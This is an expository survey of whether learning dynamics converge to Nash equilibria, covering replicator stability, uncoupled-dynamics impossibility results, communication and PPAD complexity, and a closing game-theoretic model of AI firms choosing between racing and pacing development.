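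*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that volume is preserved under all the "follow the regularised leader" rules in continuous time, a family that includes the replicator dynamic. Each action has a score equal to the total payoff it would have earned so far, and a player's strategy depends only on that player's own scores. Each score rises at a rate equal to the action's current payoff, which depends only on the other players' strategies, and so only on their scores. Raising one of Row's scores therefore has no direct effect on how fast Row's scores rise. As a result, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume in the space of scores as play moves, in every game, not only zero-sum ones.

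An equilibrium that uses every action corresponds to a single point in the space of score differences. If it were asymptotically stable, a small set of starting points around it would shrink towards that point and lose volume. The dynamics preserve volume in this space, so such an equilibrium cannot be asymptotically stable.

This argument does not apply to a strict equilibrium, because players approach it as the differences between their scores grow without limit. Suppose a driver's score for left exceeds the score for right by z. Under the replicator dynamic, the driver keeps left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is between 1 and 2, this probability is between 73% and 88%. If every value in that range rises by 4, z is between 5 and 6 and the probability is between 99.3% and 99.8%. The driver's possible strategies are then almost identical, although the range of z is as wide as before.

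For equilibria that use only some actions, Flokas and colleagues applied the same argument to the smaller game with just those actions. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under these rules. Together, these results show that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. Flokas and colleagues also proved that, for rules like the replicator dynamic, any larger asymptotically stable region must contain at least one cell of the payoff table, as Shapley's cycle does.

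Real players adjust in steps and often see only the payoffs they received. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, extended the equivalence to such players. Since a run of unlucky payoffs can always push play away, stability here means that play stays close and converges with a probability as near to one as desired. The result also requires the steps to shrink at a suitable rate. Giannou and colleagues found that the same equilibria are stable as when players know more.

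The instability result for mixed equilibria is weaker than it sounds, because the argument doesn't show that play moves far from the equilibrium. In matching pennies, even when play is at the equilibrium, one side of the coin wins for Row in each round, and Row adjusts by a full step in response. Play therefore can't stay within less than one step of the equilibrium, which is enough to violate the definition of stability.

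The equivalence matters most for games with no pure equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that such games have a mixed equilibrium, but these learners will not return to any mixed equilibrium after a disturbance, even one that is easy to compute. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that linear programming can find an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game, yet basic evolutionary dynamics are not attracted to it if it is mixed.

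Flokas and colleagues say the existence theorem has influenced public policy because it seems to show that pursuing individual profit is compatible with a stable society. They argue that societies do not stabilise themselves unless the game has a pure equilibrium. This political conclusion goes further than their own theorem, which covers one family of learning rules and one demanding kind of stability. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, yet learners who start near its mixed equilibrium stay near it.

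### Mixed equilibria that play stays near

So and Ma asked which mixed equilibria have this weaker kind of stability and found that it is connected to whether the players could all do better.

Suppose both players in a two-by-two game move slightly away from a mixed equilibrium, with Row changing the probability of its first strategy by u and Column by v. Each player's gain over keeping to the equilibrium strategy while the other moves is then auv for Row and buv for Column, where a and b are constants that depend on their payoffs. In a coordination game a and b have the same sign, so some joint move benefits both players. In matching pennies the signs differ, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Play therefore leaves the equilibrium if both players can gain by moving together, and otherwise circles it.

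An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative makes every player strictly better off. So and Ma proved that, with any number of players, a mixed equilibrium that is "locally uniformly stable" is weakly Pareto optimal among nearby strategies, by the measure of gain just described. Local uniform stability requires the eigenvalues to be purely imaginary at the equilibrium and at all points near it, for every way players might adjust in directions that raise their own payoffs. They describe the result as a form of collective rationality that emerges from selfish learning.

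However, So and Ma's measure of gain ignores any part of a player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Suppose that in matching pennies each player also receives 10 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player's incentives change, so the equilibrium and the learning dynamics stay the same, and each player earns 5 on average. If both showed heads 60% of the time, Row would average 6.04 and Column 5.96. The equilibrium is still optimal in So and Ma's sense, although both players would prefer the 60% outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't show that stable mixed equilibria are good for the players.

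So and Ma also showed how players can converge to such equilibria. In each round of their model, players move part of the way towards a smoothed best reply, which favours better actions without choosing them with certainty. In matching pennies with a smoothing parameter of 0.1, if Column shows heads 51% of the time, Row's smoothed best reply is heads about 60% of the time. If both players move 1% of the way each round, their squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per round. If they move 5% of the way, it grows by about 15%. In the drivers' game with the same smoothing, play leaves the coin-toss equilibrium however small the steps.

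The general theorem assumes that the equilibrium is unique and locally uniformly stable, and that play starts near it. Players then converge to a point near the equilibrium, and less smoothing brings that point closer but requires smaller steps. The overall error after T rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√T. So and Ma proved only that some kinds of smoothing fail when the equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, though they expect almost all do.

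Such equilibria may be rare in two-player games. Hofbauer and Sigmund had already studied fully mixed equilibria from which the players can't both gain by deviating. They reported that these exist only in games that are zero-sum after rescaling and removing the payoffs that players can't influence. They also conjectured that any isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that is stable under the two-population replicator dynamic is of this type. Work by So and Ma reaches a similar conclusion for any number of players, but assumes a stronger form of stability.

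### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists use a different test. John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, in work on how animals fight, and a 1973 paper with George Price made it widely known. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a small enough minority using any other strategy earns less than the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an equivalent test, which requires that no other strategy earn more against the stable strategy than the stable strategy earns against itself. If another strategy earns the same, the stable strategy must earn more against the other strategy than the other strategy earns against itself.

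In Mailath's example, traders who are bold half the time and cautious otherwise pass this test. Every strategy earns 1.5 on average against them, so the equilibrium is not strict. But if a few newcomers are bold with some other probability m, the original strategy earns 2(½ − m)² more against a newcomer than newcomers earn against each other. Bolder newcomers, for instance, lose more often because they fail to agree with each other.

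Under the replicator dynamic in a single population, every evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable, even if the equilibrium is not strict. This is consistent with the result that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict, because that result assumes a separate population for each role. In a single population, bold traders meet other bold traders, so an increase in their numbers reduces their own payoff. The diagonal entry of the Jacobian, which is zero with separate populations, is therefore −½ in the traders' game, and play returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance.

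Now suppose buyers meet only sellers, and each group learns separately. A and B are both −½, so the eigenvalues are ½ and −½ and the same equilibrium is a saddle. A disturbance that makes both groups slightly bolder shrinks, but one that makes buyers bolder and sellers more cautious grows until all buyers are bold and all sellers are cautious. That outcome is a strict equilibrium, but traders can't coordinate on it if they can't tell who is the buyer and who is the seller.

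Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if players can act differently in different roles, each evolutionarily stable strategy corresponds to a strict equilibrium, so evolutionary stability adds nothing to the concept of strict equilibrium. Evolutionary stability is therefore most useful for a single population whose members do not have distinct roles.

No existence theorem guarantees an evolutionarily stable strategy. Standard rock, paper, scissors has none, because an even mixture and rock both earn zero against rock. If a win instead adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the even mixture becomes evolutionarily stable and attracts play from every starting point where all three actions are in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if a loss subtracts more than a win adds, play spirals outwards until it passes close to all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors in turn.

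### Learning rules that make mixed equilibria attract

The zeros on the diagonal also suggest how a different learning rule could make a mixed equilibrium attract play. Under such a rule, a player's adjustment would have to depend on their own current strategy and pull it back toward the equilibrium.

One example is the best-response dynamic, in which a small fraction of each population switches at every moment to a best reply to current play. Everyone else keeps their old action, so each population's mixture changes gradually. In matching pennies, the share of each population playing heads moves toward one half. The sum of the two shares' distances from one half falls by about 63% per unit of time, and play converges to the equilibrium. Random variation in people's payoffs can have a similar effect, because averaging many people's best replies then gives a smoothed best reply. By contrast,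 Giannou and colleagues found that noise in what players observe does not help play converge if the players keep adding up past payoffs.

Optimistic rules, which treat the latest payoffs as a forecast, work in a related way. Row responds to the change in Column's strategy, which itself depends on Row's strategy. In matching pennies the resulting diagonal entries are negative, so play spirals inwards. In the drivers' game they are positive, so the equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins remains unstable.

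Imitation can also stabilise a mixed equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in games like matching pennies, play converges to the equilibrium if each imitator observes at least two other people instead of one. In the limit where imitators observe very many people, the eigenvalues are still imaginary, so play converges entirely because of terms that the two-by-two test leaves out.

Even coordination games can have stable mixtures if people differ in how much they observe. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023) modelled newcomers who observe some members of a population and choose the best reply to what they see. If every newcomer observes the same number of people, and more than one, no mixture is stable. A mixture can be stable if some newcomers observe few people and others observe many.

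Suppose two people earn 1.5 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Of the newcomers to the population, 55% observe two people and choose A if at least one of them did. The rest observe a very large number of people and choose B as long as p, the share of the population choosing A, is below 40%. The share of newcomers choosing A is then 0.55(2p − p²), which equals p when p is about 18%. If p moves slightly above or below this value, newcomers' choices bring it back. At this equilibrium, about 30% of meetings end in a mismatch.

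This stable state isn't a Nash equilibrium, because about a third of the poorly informed newcomers choose A even though it earns 0.27 on average and B earns 0.82. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in markets where professionals deal with first-time buyers and sellers. They cite a study of wholesale used-car auctions in which bargaining failed about 35% of the time when the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price. That figure is consistent with their model but doesn't show that differences in information about other people's behaviour caused the failures.

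## Whether any learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game

A learning rule that converges in one game often cycles in another. Since the 1950s researchers have proposed dozens of rules, often with the aim of reaching equilibrium, but nobody has shown that any deterministic rule that players could feasibly follow reaches it in every game. Several theorems explain part of this failure. The earliest assume limits on what players know about each other. Later ones drop that assumption and rely on the shape of the set of equilibria, or on how hard equilibria are to compute.

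### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

In an uncoupled dynamic, a player's changes of strategy may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and the replicator dynamic are all uncoupled. The condition is natural because people can observe others' actions much more easily than their payoffs.

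Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if players adjust their play smoothly and without using each other's payoffs, no single rule for adjusting converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They did not assume that players try to raise their payoffs or are rational in any other way. If players could use each other's payoffs, they could all calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

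One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by showing a different side from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. They then assume that an uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in this game and in all games close to it.

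1. Raise what player 3 earns by showing heads against player 1's tails from 1 to about 1.04. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must now show heads 51% of the time in equilibrium. The other two still toss fair coins.
2. The dynamic has to be at rest at this new equilibrium, so player 1 stays at 51% when the others are at 50%.
3. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and player 1's rule ignores player 3's payoffs. So player 1 also stays at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

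A player who drifts slightly away from the equilibrium of Jordan's game therefore has no tendency to return while the others stay put. The matrix describing how small disturbances evolve has a zero diagonal, as it does under the replicator dynamic, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell count a dynamic as convergent only if small disturbances die away exponentially. That requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero. The argument applies to every smooth uncoupled rule that comes to rest at the equilibria of these games.

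Under the replicator dynamic, a disturbance in which all three players lean equally towards heads shrinks, because each then prefers tails. Every other small disturbance has a part that spirals outwards. The theorem doesn't cover the best-response dynamic, under which play converges to the centre in matching pennies, because that dynamic isn't smooth. A player's direction of change jumps at the point of indifference.

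Learning can also fail to reach a pure equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Further out, the preferred point is also rotated, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. This equilibrium is strict. But if one player stays at some point near the centre, an uncoupled rule has to bring the other to the best reply, since the first player might have payoffs that make staying there optimal. The best reply is always further out, so the two players drive each other away from the centre. Under ordinary learning rules, strict equilibria attract play in finite games, but not necessarily in games with continuous choices.

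Uncoupled dynamics converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family can give a player information about the other's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, Row can work out Column's payoffs by reversing the signs of Row's own.

Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium concept or the way players reach it must involve some coordination. They also point out that Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest conditions for equilibrium require rational players to know only their own payoffs and the others' choices. An uncoupled learner uses exactly this information, but it isn't enough to guarantee that learners who start out of equilibrium will reach one.

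### Adding memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that the next change in strategy depends only on current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules that also keep a record of past payoffs, which they call higher-order dynamics. They started from gradient play, in which players shift probability towards actions that earn more, at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff. In one higher-order version, a player keeps a running average that follows each action's payoff with a short delay. The gap between the payoff and this average shows how fast the payoff is changing, so the player can respond to a forecast instead of the current payoff. Optimistic multiplicative weights does much the same in discrete steps.

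In Toonsi and Shamma's simulation of Jordan's game, play converged to the equilibrium even though only one of the three players used such a forecast. They also proved that, in games where payoffs come from pairwise interactions, every isolated, fully mixed equilibrium has some uncoupled higher-order rule that converges to it from nearby starting points. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

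But no single rule of this type works for all these games. If a linear higher-order rule converges in Jordan's game, multiplying one player's payoffs by some constant makes the equilibrium unstable. In one example, each player's probability of heads changes at a rate equal to half the forecast payoff advantage of heads over tails, and all three players forecast one unit of time ahead from an average with a very short delay. The eigenvalues show that play near the equilibrium converges only if player 1's payoffs are between about an eighth and eight times their original size. Rescaling the payoffs changes neither the best replies nor the equilibrium, but it does change how strongly player 1 reacts.

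Toonsi and Shamma's existence result also covers some equilibria that sensible learners should not reach. In the drivers' game, some higher-order rules converge to the equilibrium where both drivers toss coins. But Toonsi and Shamma proved that any such rule must itself be unstable, so a player who faces constant payoffs may never settle on the action that earns the most. They conclude that these rules are unsuitable as models of learning. Their theorem shows that each equilibrium it covers has a rule that converges to it, but it gives players no way to find that rule without already knowing the game.

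### Random search

Players can also search at random and stop when they reach an equilibrium. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each knows only whether their own action is a best reply. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solved this problem with a simple rule. A player repeats their action if it is a best reply and no one changed actions between the last two rounds. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. In any game with a pure equilibrium, players who follow this rule will, with probability one, eventually reach such an equilibrium and stay there.

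Remembering only the last round is not enough to reach equilibrium in every game. Under such a rule, a player who is already making a best reply has to repeat their action, because the others may be making best replies too, and play must stay at an equilibrium once it gets there. In some games, play can then never reach the only pure equilibrium, because a player who is making a best reply would have to change actions first. With two rounds of memory, players can use repetition as a signal. If they repeat a combination of actions that isn't an equilibrium, at least one of them is not making a best reply and changes their action, and then everyone resumes the search.

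Hart and Mas-Colell use longer blocks of rounds for mixed equilibria. A player continues the pattern if the latest block exactly repeats the one before and the player's action frequencies in it are nearly a best reply to the other players' frequencies. The players' time-average play then converges to an approximate equilibrium, and a closer approximation requires longer memory.

The averages can conceal odd behaviour. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads, then both show tails, and then repeat this. Each has shown heads half the time, so each player's frequencies are a best reply to the other's. Under the rule they continue this pattern forever, and Row wins every round. Hart and Mas-Colell found that a limited memory of past rounds can't guarantee that the players' current probabilities also converge to an approximate equilibrium. Players can guarantee this with finite memory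 if they can choose what to keep track of.

Random search is also slow. Suppose ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. The chance that they all pick their equilibrium actions in a given round is about one in a thousand, and they must then do so again in the next round. The search therefore takes roughly a million rounds. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

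### How much players have to communicate

Exponential delay is unavoidable when players initially know only their own payoffs. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, counted how many bits of information players must exchange to reach equilibrium, even with the most efficient method. Their proof for pure equilibria uses a standard problem in which two people each hold a list of items from the same catalogue and want to know whether the lists overlap. In the worst case, they must exchange as many bits as there are items in the catalogue.

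In Hart and Mansour's game, n players have two actions each, so the payoff table has 2ⁿ cells. The players form two teams, each with its own list of cells. Everyone on a team earns 2 when play is in a cell on that team's list. Otherwise, two of its members play matching pennies against each other for smaller stakes, so one of them always wants to switch. A cell is therefore a pure equilibrium if and only if it is on both lists. Any procedure that finds a pure equilibrium, or establishes that there is none, also determines whether the lists overlap, which takes at least 2ⁿ bits of communication. If each player reveals one bit per round through their choice of action, 20 players need at least 52,000 rounds and 40 players need at least 27 billion.

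Hart and Mansour also showed that the number of bits players must exchange to reach an exact mixed equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their proof uses a version of Jordan's game in which one player's equilibrium probability encodes another player's whole payoff table. The size of the table can't be the only reason for these exponential bounds, because the number of bits needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially.

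Hart and Mansour's methods do not work for approximate equilibria, which always exist and have short descriptions, so they left that case open. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein settled it in 2017 by proving that, for a small enough fixed error, the communication needed still grows exponentially with the number of players, even if the procedure can use randomness and a small fraction of the players may be far from a best reply. For two players with N actions each, the number of bits grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. This bound is less discouraging, because the players could tell each other their N² payoffs. But it rules out reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium as fast as low-regret players reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which takes a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of N.

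### A game whose equilibria form a loop

All these limits apply to players who start without knowing each other's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped this condition. Their theorem covers every deterministic, continuous rule that maps current strategies to later ones, including rules that use everyone's payoffs. They require only that play never leave an equilibrium once it is there. Their example is a game from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

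| | Column: left | Column: centre | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, which form a cycle: top-left, top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre, bottom-left and back to top-left. Neighbours in the cycle differ in only one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture of two neighbours is therefore also an equilibrium, and the whole set of equilibria is a closed loop with six straight sides. The loop lies in a four-dimensional space of strategies, since two probabilities are enough to describe each player's mixture.

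Suppose that all play converges robustly to this loop. Then there is a thin tube around the loop that play from every starting point eventually enters and never leaves. The space of strategies has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk continuously to a point within that space. Running the dynamic for long enough on every stage of this shrinking moves all the stages into the tube, but leaves the loop itself in place because its points are equilibria. The loop could then be shrunk to a point without leaving the tube. This is impossible, because the loop runs all the way round the tube, like a rubber band inside a bicycle tyre.

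Milionis and colleagues made the argument with the Conley index, an algebraic description of an attractor based on the holes in a region around it. The index is the same for every region in which play stays and converges to the attractor. If the loop attracted all play, one could calculate its index from the whole strategy space, which has no holes, or from the thin tube, which has one. The two answers differ, so no such dynamic exists, whatever equation defines it.

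In the 2022 version of their paper, Milionis and colleagues considered dynamics that can also run backwards in time. If such a dynamic makes the loop attract nearby play, it must have another resting point, away from the loop, that isn't an equilibrium.

### What counts as convergence

The theorem depends on a demanding definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues require a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium. It must also have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other, such as those on the loop.

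They describe a dynamic on a disc that shows why this matters. Points on the edge do not move, and every point inside the disc moves straight up, slowing to a stop at the edge. In the everyday sense, the dynamic converges to the edge. But if play stops at the top, tiny nudges can move it along the edge to the bottom, and after another nudge into the disc, the dynamic carries it back up to the top. No measure of progress can fall along every upward path and also stay constant around the edge.

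In February 2026 Biggar and colleagues separated three definitions that are easy to confuse:

- Nash convergence means that play from every starting point approaches some equilibrium.
- Uniform Nash convergence also requires a Lyapunov function that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium. This ensures that at least some equilibria are stable.
- Global Nash convergence also requires that play stay at every equilibrium, and that the Lyapunov function be constant on each connected set of equilibria.

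The 2023 theorem rules out only global convergence. Dynamics that satisfy the other two definitions exist in every game, including the one with the loop. The simplest moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium from every starting point. Requiring that play stay at every equilibrium doesn't make convergence harder, because one can slow a dynamic down so that it stops exactly at the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues' claim that every dynamic must fail to converge from certain starting points is therefore too strong if "converge" has its everyday meaning.

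The theorem also uses a degenerate game. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best replies than actions it uses. Here, all three of Column's actions are best replies if Row chooses middle. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes such ties, and the game then has a finite, odd number of isolated equilibria. An isolated point has no hole, so the argument about the loop no longer applies. Milionis and colleagues had already proved that every non-degenerate game has a dynamic that converges by their definition. Ties are common in games with several moves, though, because two plans that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff.

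Milionis and colleagues partly answer the question for games without ties. In games close to their example, no dynamic converges in their sense to the set of approximate equilibria, for errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This assumes that players stop adjusting as soon as they reach any approximate equilibrium, but real learners might well continue while they can still gain a little. The theorem also doesn't cover rules with random choices, such as the search by repetition, and it extends to players with memory only under further assumptions.

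### Why an equilibrium is hard to compute

Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires knowing where it is. Computer scientists call a problem tractable, and put it in the class P, if some method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to another class, PPAD. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, for much the same reason that a path with a start must have an end in a network made up only of separate paths and loops. The network can be exponentially large, so following the path to its end may take far too long.

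Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players in 2006. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The result also holds for approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

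The difficulty of computing equilibria limits all learning rules, including those that use everyone's payoffs. If players could compute each step quickly and always came close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of steps, simulating them would be a fast way to find equilibria. So unless P equals PPAD, every deterministic rule with quickly computed steps will, in some games, either need more than a polynomial number of steps to come close to equilibrium or never do so. The argument doesn't rule out a rule of this kind that eventually comes close in every game.

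Biggar and colleagues asked whether any learning rule could reach equilibrium in every game. They call a dynamic locally tractable if players can compute each step in polynomial time, no matter how many steps they need. None of the convergent dynamics they describe seem to be locally tractable. For two families of dynamics and one broader class, they proved that local tractability would imply that certain complexity classes are equal, though most researchers believe they are different.

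The first family contains the dynamics that move directly towards a chosen equilibrium. If players could quickly compute the direction at even one point, they would have a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding that equilibrium is easy. With two players, each equilibrium condition becomes a quadratic inequality in the position along the line, and solving these inequalities locates the equilibrium. One step of the dynamic would therefore let players find an equilibrium of any game quickly, and P would equal PPAD.

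Dynamics in the other family give each equilibrium its own region. They cut the strategy space into parallel slabs, with a flat boundary through every second equilibrium. Play on a boundary moves towards the equilibrium there, and play inside a slab ends up at the equilibrium in that slab. Near a boundary, the two directions blend so that the dynamic has no jumps. In the drivers' game, a single boundary would run through the equilibrium where both drivers toss coins, with "both left" on one side and "both right" on the other, much as under the replicator dynamic.

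If players could compute these directions quickly, they could also quickly test whether a game has more than one equilibrium, by picking a random point and checking whether the dynamic's direction there points exactly at an equilibrium. If the game has only one, it always does. If there are several, the blending makes it miss from almost every point. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where someone can quickly check a proof of a "yes". A quick randomized test would therefore imply that NP equals RP, the class of problems that such tests can solve without ever giving a false "yes".

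The third result covers every uniformly convergent dynamic for which players can quickly compute both the steps and a Lyapunov function. If such a dynamic existed, players could find an equilibrium by taking steps that improve a score, the Lyapunov function, until no step improves it further. Problems of this kind form the class PLS, which also includes finding a pure equilibrium in a potential game. All of PPAD would therefore lie within PLS, and since CLS is the class of problems that belong to both, PPAD would equal CLS. Most researchers don't expect this, though it would be less surprising than P equalling PPAD.

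### An open conjecture

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, in general, if a locally tractable, Nash-convergent dynamic exists for every game, then P equals PPAD. Their main evidence is their three theorems and the long record of failed attempts to find such a dynamic. The conjecture is difficult to prove because the dynamic may take exponentially many steps, so computing each step quickly doesn't guarantee finding the equilibrium quickly. Other fields have systems whose next step is easy to compute but whose endpoint is far harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

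Their own proofs treat the dynamic as a black box, using only its direction at one or more points to solve a hard problem. To test whether this method could prove the whole conjecture, they devised a contest between a prover and an adversary. The adversary claims to have a convergent dynamic for some game. The prover may ask for the dynamic's next step at polynomially many points, and must then name an approximate equilibrium. The adversary wins if the prover fails and some convergent dynamic fits all the answers.

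The adversary can always win in some game, unless P equals PPAD. At every point the prover asks about, the adversary reports a tiny step in essentially the direction of Nash's 1951 map. The prover could have calculated this without help, so the answers add no information. Afterwards, the adversary describes a dynamic that takes exactly these steps at the queried points, jumps straight to an equilibrium from almost everywhere else, and blends the two within tiny balls around the points. Most of the proof shows that play can't get trapped in a cycle among these balls.

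A black-box proof of the conjecture is therefore unlikely, although a proof that examines how the steps are computed could still succeed. The contest isn't evidence that the conjecture is false, because players couldn't compute the adversary's dynamic without already knowing an equilibrium.

### Hard cases and ordinary games

Someone who uses equilibrium to predict a particular market can reply that these theorems concern the worst case, and that no trader or commuter has to play every game. Hart and Mas-Colell need only one counterexample and the games close to it, Milionis and colleagues need a game with a loop of equilibria, and PPAD-completeness means only that equilibria are hard to compute in some games.

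This reply is strongest for the results about communication. Hart and Mansour's players can have any payoffs in each of 2ⁿ cells, but real payoffs can usually be described much more briefly. A commuter's travel time depends on how many cars are on the road, not on exactly which drivers are in them. With two roads and 20 commuters, a payoff function consists of 40 travel times instead of about a million numbers, so the commuters could describe their payoffs to each other quickly. But a short description doesn't always make equilibria easy to compute. The payoff table of a two-player game with 100 actions each contains only 20,000 numbers, yet finding an equilibrium in two-player games is PPAD-complete.

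The reply is also incomplete because the difficulty extends beyond a few contrived games. Hart and Mansour considered games in which a coin toss decides each player's better action against every combination of the others' actions. In these games, even the average amount of communication needed to find a pure equilibrium or rule one out grows exponentially with the number of players. Few real games are random in this way, but the result means one can't dismiss the hard cases merely as rare.

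A structure that guarantees convergence does not always make it fast. Hart and Mansour proved that players may need an exponential amount of communication to reach equilibrium even in games where every sequence of individual improvements must end, such as potential games. With n players and four actions each, the number of bits grows at least in proportion to 2 to the power n/2. The six commuters, though, needed only three switches. Predicting that players who make individual improvements will reach an equilibrium in time therefore requires further evidence about the payoffs.

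## Games with several equilibria: races between AI developers

Knowing that an equilibrium exists is little help when a game has several and they differ in what we want to predict. The two drivers on the narrow road pass safely whether they both keep left or both keep right, so it hardly matters which equilibrium they reach. But some models of competition between AI developers have one equilibrium in which the developers race until there is a disaster, and another in which they hold back and there is none.

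### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold. It then occurs at a rate of λ per unit of time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm with capability A whose rival has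 capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β, so it gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains if both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at the rate r.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. They can pace, developing at speed g so that they stay on the threshold forever, or they can race forever. As a multiple of current profit, each firm's discounted future profits are then

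pacing: P = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing: R = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ).

The formula for racing assumes that λ is the same at every distance above the threshold. If the risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ):

| Disaster rate λ | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
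|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between these regions, 0.5 and 1, depend on how much growth a firm gives up to avoid the risk. If both firms pace, each firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, so joint restraint is worthwhile if λ is at least 0.5. A leader who paces alone while its rival races to catch up gives up (1 − g)α = 1, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. It will do this only if λ is greater than 1. Between the boundaries, each firm wants to match the other's choice.

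These equilibria are Markov perfect, which means that each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and is a best reply from every possible starting point. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, but racing and pacing both satisfy it, so it doesn't determine the outcome. If λ is 0.8 and both firms race, the probability of a disaster is 55% within one unit of time and 91% within three, and a disaster is certain in the long run. If they pace, the probability is zero.

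Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. A firm gains from slowing down only if its rival responds by pacing too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader paces until its rival catches up but the rival never stops racing, the leader's value is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout.

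Even firms that use the pacing strategy may end up racing, depending on where they start. If they are tied above the threshold, they first have to pause and bear the risk until the threshold catches up, which is worthwhile only if the wait is short. With the numbers above and λ at 0.8, they would race forever if the wait were longer than about 0.1 units of time. With λ at 1.2, the limit is still just under 0.2. So if AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the model predicts a race even where the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

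### A limit on disaster in every equilibrium

Firms might also base their decisions on the whole history of the race. For example, each might pace as long as the other always has, and race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the risk never rises above the upper boundary, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower boundary stays the same. But memory also creates new equilibria, which makes the prediction less definite. If firms are patient enough, in some of these equilibria they take turns at risky development, so both earn more than they would by pacing.

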